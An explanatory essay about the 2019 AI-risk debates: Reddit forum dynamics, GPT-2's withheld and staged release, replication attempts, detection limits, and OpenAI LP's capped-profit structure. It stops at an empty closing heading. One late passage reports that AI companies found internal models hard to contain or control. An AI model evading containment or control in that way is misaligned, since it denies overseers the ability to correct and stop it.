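# The AI-risk debate on Reddit in 2019: GPT-2, OpenAI LP and Human Compatible

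## Where Reddit discussed AI risk, and what machine-learning researchers thought of it before 2019

In 2019 three events set off arguments on the discussion website Reddit, and among machine-learning researchers at large, about the risks of artificial intelligence. In February OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word of a text and therefore able to write text. OpenAI declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to deceive others. In March OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In October Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book about how people might lose control of the machines they build. The natural place for researchers to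 argue about these events on Reddit was r/MachineLearning, the site's main forum for machine-learning researchers, engineers and students, which people often associate with scepticism about AI risk.

"AI risk" covered two different worries. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm, for example by mass-producing false news. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot be stopped. A program that writes convincing propaganda can do damage without having goals of its own, and keeping it away from propagandists might help. Secrecy offers much less protection against a system that its own makers cannot stop. Someone can consistently worry a good deal about one risk and dismiss the other. The disputes of 2019 often confused the two, which was easy to do because OpenAI, the laboratory at the centre of them, was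 concerned with both.

### How a Reddit forum works

Reddit consists of forums, called "subreddits", that users create around a topic and whose names begin with "r/". *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a user starts a thread by posting a text or a link, other users comment, and replies nest under the comments they answer. Moderators, who are users themselves, set and enforce each forum's rules. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes largely determine what later visitors see. Most people write under pseudonyms, so readers may not be able to tell a professor from a first-year student. Guests usually use their own names in an AMA ("ask me anything"), a scheduled session in which they answer users' questions.

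For posts within a forum, *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) gives the ranking formula that Reddit then used:

hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

The logarithm is base 10, so a post with 100 net votes ranks level with one that has 1,000 but is twelve and a half hours older. Going from 1 net vote to 10 raises a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so a few early voters have a large effect on its rank.

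*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports an experiment on Reddit itself. Over five months from September 2013, a program randomly upvoted, downvoted or, for comparison, left alone about 190,000 new posts and comments. One extra upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not reliably raise a comment's. One downvote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%. Timing also matters for comments. Gizmodo reported an analysis by the software engineer Max Woolf in which the first comment ended up on top in 17% of threads, and one of the first five did in 56%.

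Voters also don't necessarily read what they vote on. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged the activity of 309 volunteers for a year and found that the volunteers voted on 73% of the posts they rated before opening the content or the comments. The volunteers were self-selected, so the exact figure may not hold for the whole site. Still, it fits what Paul Graham (2009) called the "Fluff Principle" in *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, that whatever is easiest to judge takes over a site ranked by votes unless someone prevents it. Graham was writing about Hacker News, the rival forum he founded. He thought the worst danger in its comments was the dumb joke, and that the most tempting kind was the witty put-down.

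Reddit users broadly reward jokes in the same way. Marsh (2016), in *People seem to really enjoy the mix of humour and intelligence*, says that humour plays "a vital role in achieving upvotes" across the site, and that the large science forums ban jokes for this reason. Their users mostly objected to upvoted jokes pushing useful comments down the page, rather than to the jokes themselves.

Specialist forums look different, however. In *r/science*, Jones, Colusso and colleagues (2019) sorted 2,056 comments from that forum by type. Banter averaged 5.4 points, while comments questioning a study's methods averaged 94.9. There were only 32 of the latter, and r/science discourages jokes, so the gap probably somewhat overstates voters' preference for criticism. In *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017) compared eleven forums and found that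 high-scoring comments in the expert ones relied less on the forum's stock vocabulary, which they interpreted as a preference for new information over recycled jokes. Neither team studied r/MachineLearning, but judging from the most similar forums, my best guess is that a sharp technical objection did at least as well there as a joke.

Voting also favours views that most of a forum already holds. In the survey behind *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they shared and 65.4% of those they did not. This bias is milder than one might expect, but it applies to every vote. Participants in the gun debates examined in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) also held back from commenting because they expected mass downvoting. For *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) observed r/unpopularopinion,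 a forum created for minority views, from January to March 2019 and interviewed ten users and moderators. They concluded that the opinions reaching even this forum's front page were those of its largest group, young white men. The study was small, but the mechanism is plausible.

### The forums that discussed AI

r/MachineLearning was growing very fast. The yearly figures in The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a page in a directory of online communities, add up to roughly 515,000 members at the end of 2018, of whom some 444,000 had joined in the previous two years. Another 335,000 followed in 2019. There were nowhere near that many machine-learning researchers in the world, so most members must have been students, engineers and onlookers, and a popular comment there is poor evidence of what researchers as a profession believed. The forum's purpose was nonetheless research. Analytics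 India Magazine's *Top 11 Artificial Intelligence Reddit Threads You Should Follow In 2019* described it as a place for research-oriented enthusiasts to share papers.

The same directory page reproduces a notice from r/MachineLearning that sends various topics elsewhere, among them "AGI -> /r/singularity". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The notice looks at least partly like housekeeping, since it also redirects beginners, career questions and datasets, so it may not reflect scepticism about AGI. This evidence also doesn't show whether the notice existed in 2019, because the directory displayed it in late 2026 without saying when the moderators wrote it. Another listing in The Hive Index, from when the forum had 2.6 million members, lacks the notice, but the directory may have written its own description there instead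 of copying the forum's.

The subreddit r/singularity covers "everything pertaining to the technological singularity", according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer foresee what comes next. The forum's scope includes both enthusiasm for that prospect and dread of it.

r/ControlProblem takes its name from a term in AI safety research. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the "control problem" and the "alignment problem" both concern keeping AI systems from acting against human goals, and that people often confuse them although they are distinct. Loss-of-control risk is thus the forum's whole subject, where on r/MachineLearning it was an occasional intrusion. r/slatestarcodex grew up around *Slate Star Codex*, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who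 wrote about AI risk often and took it seriously. Many of its readers also knew LessWrong, the website where much of the early worry about superintelligent machines took shape. None of these three forums appears among the eleven that Analytics India Magazine recommended for following AI in 2019.

This account of the 2019 threads relies on what other people wrote about them, not on the threads themselves. Writers usually quote a Reddit comment because it is funny, angry or unusually clear, and they choose from comments that voters have already filtered. Comments that moderators deleted or that nobody upvoted tend to be left out. A quoted comment is therefore good evidence that someone held a view and that it attracted notice, but it is little evidence of how many others agreed or whether the pseudonymous commenter did research at all.

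### What researchers thought, 2014 to 2018

David Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, gives one of the fuller descriptions of the mood inside the field. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was then just starting to overtake other methods. Krueger entered the field largely because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and he later initiated a public statement about that risk, signed by leading AI researchers. His account of what colleagues said to him is valuable, but he is looking back over more than a decade, and his low opinion of their arguments comes from someone who took a side in the dispute.

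Krueger arrived expecting the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought much about the matter. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. That changed in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could far exceed human intelligence and might then wipe people out. The press repeated a simplified version of his argument, and virtually every AI researcher Krueger knew of was annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Some dismissed the book as "philosophy". Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and among the most prominent figures in deep learning, attributed the alarm to people reading too much science fiction. When Bengio sent the research group a broadcast in which he played down the concerns, Krueger answered that he sided more with the alarmists.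 The exchange ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

The best-remembered remark of the period came from Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem, if it ever arose, was too far off for anyone to work on usefully yet. One can accept this claim about timing without believing that advanced AI would be safe. The comparison is also short, funny and easy to repeat, so it suits comment sections.

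Some AI researchers were sceptical too. Russell had been speaking publicly about the risk since 2013, and he was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had co-written the field's main textbook. Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers dismissed him anyway by classing him with "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that their own methods were displacing. Krueger also suspects that, because their long-neglected technique had finally begun to work, they didn't want to hear that its success might be a problem. That is a guess about their motives, and it doesn't settle whether their objections were sound.

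By 2016 the tone had softened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast the worry as a set of technical questions, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on safety. Bengio now thought that the concern was valid and deserved a few people's attention, but that other problems were more pressing. People at conferences were now polite to Krueger. When he told a stranger that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt as if people took him for a member of a cult and wanted to change the subject.

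An observer at a 2016 meeting had a similar impression. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* records that speakers there cared about self-driving cars, healthcare systems and rigorous hazard analysis, and that the general belief was that long-term human control of AI "was not a serious issue". So the phrase "AI safety" had become respectable partly because people used it for problems other than long-term control. Outside the field, discussion of the subject still drew on films and famous names. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blog post, responded to a *New York Times* article about Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and their "feud over killer robots", and complained that anyone who brings *The Terminator* into a discussion of AGI loses the author's attention.

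These recollections don't show what proportion of researchers held each view. Krueger knew one unusually eminent laboratory well, and conference small talk is a weak guide to private opinion; researchers would give their views directly in a survey in 2019. Still, the recollections make it likely that a machine-learning researcher opening Reddit at the start of 2019 had heard of loss-of-control risk, was not very hostile to those who studied it, and thought it was for others to study.

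### OpenAI at the end of 2018

OpenAI saw it differently. Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers and engineers had founded the laboratory in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. It aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for shareholders. In keeping with its name, OpenAI said at its founding that it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It had mostly done so. When it presented GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, in June 2018, it released the code and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run.

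In April 2018 OpenAI had also published a Charter setting out how it meant to behave as AGI came closer. It committed to broadly shared benefits and to research on making AGI safe. Unusually, it promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future, and this passage drew much more attention the following year.

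## GPT-2 withheld and released in stages, February to November 2019

OpenAI acted on that warning on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post by seven of its staff on its website, presented GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Reddit users had in effect chosen those pages, because OpenAI took only pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least 3 karma, the points that come from votes. The model learned from the linked pages, so The Next Web was not quite right to tell its readers that it had learned from millions of Reddit posts.

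One of the tests OpenAI reported was LAMBADA, in which a model must predict a word that depends on a long stretch of earlier text. GPT-2 got 63% right, against a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%. The gap looks much larger in perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always split its probability equally among ten words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA without training on that test, and the previous record was 99.

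The post also included samples, one of which both sides later examined closely. OpenAI's staff wrote two sentences of fake news about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the story at length, inventing a biologist. OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

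OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. The dangers it named were all misuse risks: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. It did not suggest that GPT-2 might pursue goals of its own. It supported the decision by quoting its Charter's warning that it would publish less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Because other researchers could rebuild the model, as OpenAI acknowledged, withholding it could at most gain time.

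### Objections and replies

The decision set off a debate on Reddit and Twitter, according to Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient. His article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, has an image near the top captioned "Classic Reddit snark". Presumably at least one Reddit joke about the announcement spread widely enough for Zhang to reprint it, and the word "classic" suggests that he expected readers to know the tone. This is weak evidence of what r/MachineLearning as a whole thought. The fuller arguments come from people who wrote under their own names elsewhere.

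A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics in language processing had reacted mostly negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. The laypeople Howard spoke to were stunned by the model.

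VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was among those who called the release a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage answered that they were not confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad.

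The charge was partly true. Members of OpenAI later said in interviews that the decision was partly symbolic. They wanted to start changing norms about which results, code and models researchers should publish, and when, before much was at stake. They also wanted to frame the subject before Google released something similar in the usual way. But the worry about misuse also seems to have been real. While the model was still in development, people had urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The creation of OpenAI LP a month after the GPT-2 announcement made it easier to suspect a commercial motive.

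The complaint that only the size was new was accurate, and OpenAI called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of its predecessor. The Next Web said the headlines should simply have announced an improved text generator. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, disagreed in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang. He conceded that the method was familiar but pointed to the drop in perplexity on LAMBADA, and argued that it was valuable to learn what a familiar method could do with more data and computing power. This seems right, since how much harm a model can do depends on what it writes and hardly at all on whether its design is original. The next few years also favoured Zelikman's side. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that GPT-3, the much more capable successor,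 barely changed the model's design either.

Others worried about reproducibility. Anima Anandkumar, a director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. Zhang pointed out that people trusted OpenAI's results because it had shared its earlier code. Ryan Lowe of McGill University was less concerned, and judged in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the release met the standard of other papers in the field. Lowe noted that OpenAI had stated how many attempts each hand-picked sample took, which Lowe's own papers had not done. Lowe may well have been right about the standard, but readers still could not rerun the work.

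The deepest disagreement was over whether openness is the better defence. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing that photographs can be faked helps protect people from being fooled, while knowing about a bomb protects no one from it. Zhang thought this awareness was why society survived Photoshop, and argued that OpenAI should have made the power of GPT-2 as widely known as possible, which was best done by releasing the model. Zhang also argued that GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous, noting that the unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. This second argument was weakened somewhat when Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had judged the unselected samples from the wrong page. Zhang added a correction saying that the real ones were much closer to the showpieces.

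Zelikman replied that the danger lay in quantity. Someone could use GPT-2 to fake a consensus, a practice known as astroturfing, by posting endless short, varied comments in favour of any cause. Short comments give a model little room to contradict itself. Scepticism also doesn't help readers much when most of the accounts in a discussion are bots and nobody can tell which. Zelikman predicted that Reddit would be "basically flooded" if someone published a complete model. Zhang's comparison with Photoshop suits a single forged article but not a thousand fake commenters. Neither writer had evidence about how many people wanted to flood a forum but lacked the means.

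Howard estimated how long withholding GPT-2 would delay a copy, starting from the earlier model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model with ten times the parameters would need about 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented servers with eight processors each for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost some $50,000. Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. An organisation with $100,000 would therefore need at least a couple of months to make a copy, and many smaller groups could not afford one. Howard ended up undecided about the pause. Howard liked that it gave people time to prepare, but thought the likeliest abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford a copy, while the people trying to detect its output might not.

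EFF had a narrower complaint about procedure. OpenAI had described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. EFF objected that no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It also said OpenAI had only listed possible harms instead of rigorously assessing the risks, and asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

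### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI addressed some of this criticism in May by adopting what it called staged release, in which it published increasingly large versions of the model, with time between them to study the effects.

| 2019 | Parameters | Count OpenAI first gave | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
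| August | 774 million | 762 million | First report on the release; a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The two columns of counts describe the same models. OpenAI revised its figures between May and August, so posts from the first half of the year use the older counts, "117M" and "345M".

OpenAI gave four academic partners access to the full model under contract: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the release process, summarised the standard terms. A partner had to show OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety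 grounds. EFF had doubted that one laboratory could objectively assess its own work, and this contract also gave OpenAI a veto over the publication of outside assessments.

Other developers also withheld or delayed their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2 from its published description, and none had yet released a full-size version. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face held some models back.

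### Two attempts to copy the model

The first public challenge came in June from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he had worked about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a cluster of its specialised processors. Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

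The copy was much worse than the original. Leahy had collected his own data, used a different training algorithm to save memory, and guessed at details OpenAI had not published. He had also evaluated the model badly, partly by letting test material leak into the training data. With OpenAI's help he got proper figures, which he gave in an *Addendum*. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, his model had a perplexity of 43.79, against 18.67 for GPT-2 (OpenAI's announcement had given 18.34). On LAMBADA the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Both of Leahy's figures were worse than the records GPT-2 had broken in February, and he doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

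Leahy still decided not to publish. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers left him unconvinced, but he changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of losing control of AI. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. This reason barely depended on GPT-2, since it treated the dispute about fake news as practice for a later one about more powerful AI. He also thought that releasing his model might save someone else computing time in building a better copy. He may not have given up much by withholding it, since the model was weak.

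By contrast, two recent master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and published its weights in August, soon after OpenAI's third release. *OpenGPT-2* reported that the training used about $50,000 worth of computing, again donated by Google, which matched Howard's estimate before he doubled it. The students had no previous experience with language models and adapted most of their code from Grover. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They reasoned that if they could do this, many others could too, and that large models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text.

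The students had tried several times, without success, to get details of the model and its evaluation from OpenAI, which supports the complaint about reproducibility. They had to rebuild the dataset themselves from Reddit links, and they published it as well. Four years later, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

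Their claim about defence has held up less well. OpenAI's most accurate detector used RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same size. Outside researchers could also train detectors without the withheld weights, because in May OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting. Defenders did need the weights to study fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen texts. A fine-tuned model's output is harder to recognise.

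### What OpenAI's evidence showed

One of the three main kinds of evidence OpenAI gave for going ahead with the last release came from monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Its staff saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. In November OpenAI said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching public forums can reveal amateurs and perhaps moderately skilled spammers, but not much about governments or sophisticated criminals. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

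The second kind came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, who tested whether people believed the model's news stories. In an early test with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. For a later test without human selection, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

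The largest model was only slightly more convincing than the next largest, which people could already download, and OpenAI treated this as a reason to release it. That is a fair argument about the marginal risk, though it rests on a single news story. The difference was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The respondents' free-text answers are perhaps more worrying than the averages. Many readers could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

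OpenAI's detection program classified text correctly about 95% of the time when half of the samples were real and half came from the largest GPT-2. Its flags would be much less reliable on a forum where few posts are machine-written. If 100 of every 10,000 posts come from a machine and the program misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts, it will catch 95 of the machine posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five in six flagged posts will then be human. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writings and got recognisable propaganda from it, so misuse was at least possible.

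None of this shows whether the delay worked. If OpenAI had released everything in February and then found no misuse, it would have had the same evidence in favour of the opposite policy. The delay may have kept the model from people who would have abused it, the model may have been too erratic to be worth abusing, or some abuse may have gone unseen. The Brown students' release provides a rough check. For more than two months before November, anyone could download their comparable full-size model, and OpenAI's monitoring still found no serious misuse. This is better evidence that the immediate danger was small than that secrecy had contained it. But two months is a short time, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the threat to grow once somebody built an easy interface.

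Opinion on the staged release was still divided in August. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that the approach had not been particularly useful for something so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the staged release as a way to create historical examples for when someone builds AGI.

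### The fear and the practice in 2026

By 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay from that year in which Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

Later research supports the view that OpenAI was early. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The covert influence that people feared in 2019 looks weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which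 a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever it came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Neither result settles Zelikman's worry about crowds of fake commenters, because a crowd influences people differently from a conversation with one chatbot.

Withholding a model is no longer unusual. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and now heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Companies now have other reasons to withhold models too. Axios reported the same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models much stronger than their public ones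 and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In 2019, OpenAI's only fear about GPT-2 was that people outside the company would use it to cause harm.

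## The creation of OpenAI LP, March 2019

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said that it had moved most of its staff, around 100 people, into a new company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people.

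OpenAI did need more money. Tax filings show that it had received only $133 million of its founding pledges by 2021. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind, its Google-owned rival, spent $442 million in total that year. A nonprofit can't sell shares to close such a gap, or offer its staff equity as a start-up can.

### How the company worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as the general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the proceeds without running the business. Every investor and employee signed paperwork, headed by a big purple box, agreeing that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI also said it would keep the Charter's promise to join a like-minded rival rather than race it, even if investors then got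 nothing.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. This rule mattered from the start because board member Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the investors.

The most unusual feature was the capped profit. OpenAI negotiated a maximum return with each limited partner in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the maximum was 100 times their investment:

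investor's payout = the smaller of (value of the stake) and (100 × investment)

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. The value OpenAI had to reach before this cap took effect depends on its value when the investor bought in, which the announcement did not give. If it was $3 billion, $10 million bought a third of one per cent, and the sums work out as follows.

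| Value of the company | Value of the stake | Investor's maximum | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $10 million | $10 million | none |
| $30 billion | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| $300 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| $852 billion | $2.84 billion | $1 billion | $1.84 billion |

The table leaves out dilution, the shrinking of an early investor's percentage as a company issues new shares. If later rounds had halved that percentage, OpenAI would have had to be worth $600 billion for the investor to reach the cap. The last row shows the company's actual valuation in 2026. At that valuation, an investor with only 35% of the original percentage left would still have reached the cap.

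### Was 100 times a limit?

Critics at the time did not take the cap seriously. Vice sarcastically called such caps "extremely modest", and Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) put "only" in quotation marks when it reported that investors could earn only 100 times their money. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan compared a hundredfold return to investing early in a really good start-up, though not in a "stupidly amazing" one. Very few investments do that well, so anyone who saw OpenAI as an ordinary start-up would conclude that its investors had given up almost nothing.

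OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, and nearly all of that value would go to the nonprofit. The cap was therefore a trivial concession unless OpenAI was going to build AGI.

When OpenAI's valuation reached $300 billion in April 2025, some people who followed AI safety made the opposite complaint, that the cap had been too low all along. The best stocks and venture investments had returned between 1,000 and 10,000 times the original stake, and if AGI produced nearly unlimited wealth, even a cap of 10,000 times would leave most of it for everyone else. The arithmetic is correct, but the first investors had accepted a cap of 100 times, so it was evidently high enough to raise their money.

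By then OpenAI had already loosened it. In 2019 it had said that it expected later investors to get a lower multiple. In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025:

cap in year t = 100 × 1.2^(t − 2025)

This gives a cap of about 250 times the investment in 2030 and more than 1,000 times in 2038. In March 2019, Irpan had listed among the critics' questions how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times would not later become 1,000.

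### The reaction

Irpan did not share the post widely at first, because "lots of people were yelling". The angry side felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI for standing outside the incentives of ordinary companies, and now there was one fewer laboratory of that kind. Most people on the other side gave AGI at least a 5% chance of arriving soon. They regarded the company as a necessary evil, since a laboratory without money would have no influence over how AGI turned out. Irpan, who then put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10%, was mildly in favour.

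Irpan also noticed that the two sides made little progress because OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its reasoning in blog posts to critics who already understood it but did not think OpenAI believed it. These critics saw the talk of AGI as a cover for staying solvent, and those who had watched earlier AI companies mislead their investors had some reason to think so.

Irpan doesn't say where the yelling took place, and neither Vice nor Nonprofit Quarterly describes a Reddit thread. These pieces are evidence of what critics argued, not of what r/MachineLearning thought.

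Vice complained that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists, and that hype about AI would serve their interests. It also doubted that AGI was a coherent idea. Nonprofit Quarterly focused more on charity law, and suggested calling the rule about board members "partial inurement". Inurement means that a charity's insiders profit from its income, which American tax law forbids.

People who feared human extinction from AI also asked whether a profit motive would make OpenAI less careful. One defender of the change granted that economic incentives are dangerous by default but thought the safeguards were adequate. The defender considered the nonprofit board's control the most important safeguard and the profit cap much less important, and thought the new structure made OpenAI less likely to become a regular for-profit company. They added that a cigarette company can profit while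 other people get cancer, but nobody profits from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so self-interest should also restrain the company. The reply was that commercial pressure works in small steps, and a company might go slightly further than it should while everything still looked fine. This reply seems stronger the harder the danger is to see in advance, and people who worried about losing control of AI generally thought it would be hard to see.

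### Did the company explain the GPT-2 decision?

The attacks on OpenAI LP felt to Irpan like an extension of those on GPT-2. People who had called the withholding of the model a publicity stunt could now point to the new company as the motive.

The timing supports part of this. By 11 March OpenAI already had investors, including Khosla Ventures, and had drafted their paperwork, which would have been hard to do in the 25 days after it announced GPT-2. Its leaders almost certainly knew in February that they were raising money. GPT-2 also helped them make their case. When Nonprofit Quarterly explained why OpenAI wanted so much capital, it used GPT-2 as its example of what "sheer computing brawn" could do.

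The creation of OpenAI LP doesn't show that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for money. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the model as a product, it probably wouldn't have published the full version in November, after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in July. The theory that it wanted attention is harder to test, since it had the attention by March and a later release would not have undone that. The order of events can't settle the question either, because OpenAI had warned in its Charter about publishing less almost a year before it created OpenAI LP, but ideas about a for-profit arm were just as old. Elon Musk had proposed taking a majority stake in one in early 2018, shortly before leaving the board.

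OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because of misuse risk and created OpenAI LP to pay for computing and staff. The March announcement also mentioned danger, both from malicious people and from losing control of machines pursuing badly specified goals. The simplest explanation for both decisions is probably that OpenAI believed larger models would keep getting more capable. Such models would be riskier to publish and cost far more to build. This explains why the announcements came so close together about as well as a hidden commercial motive does, and it does not rule out that OpenAI enjoyed the publicity.

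### What became of the promises

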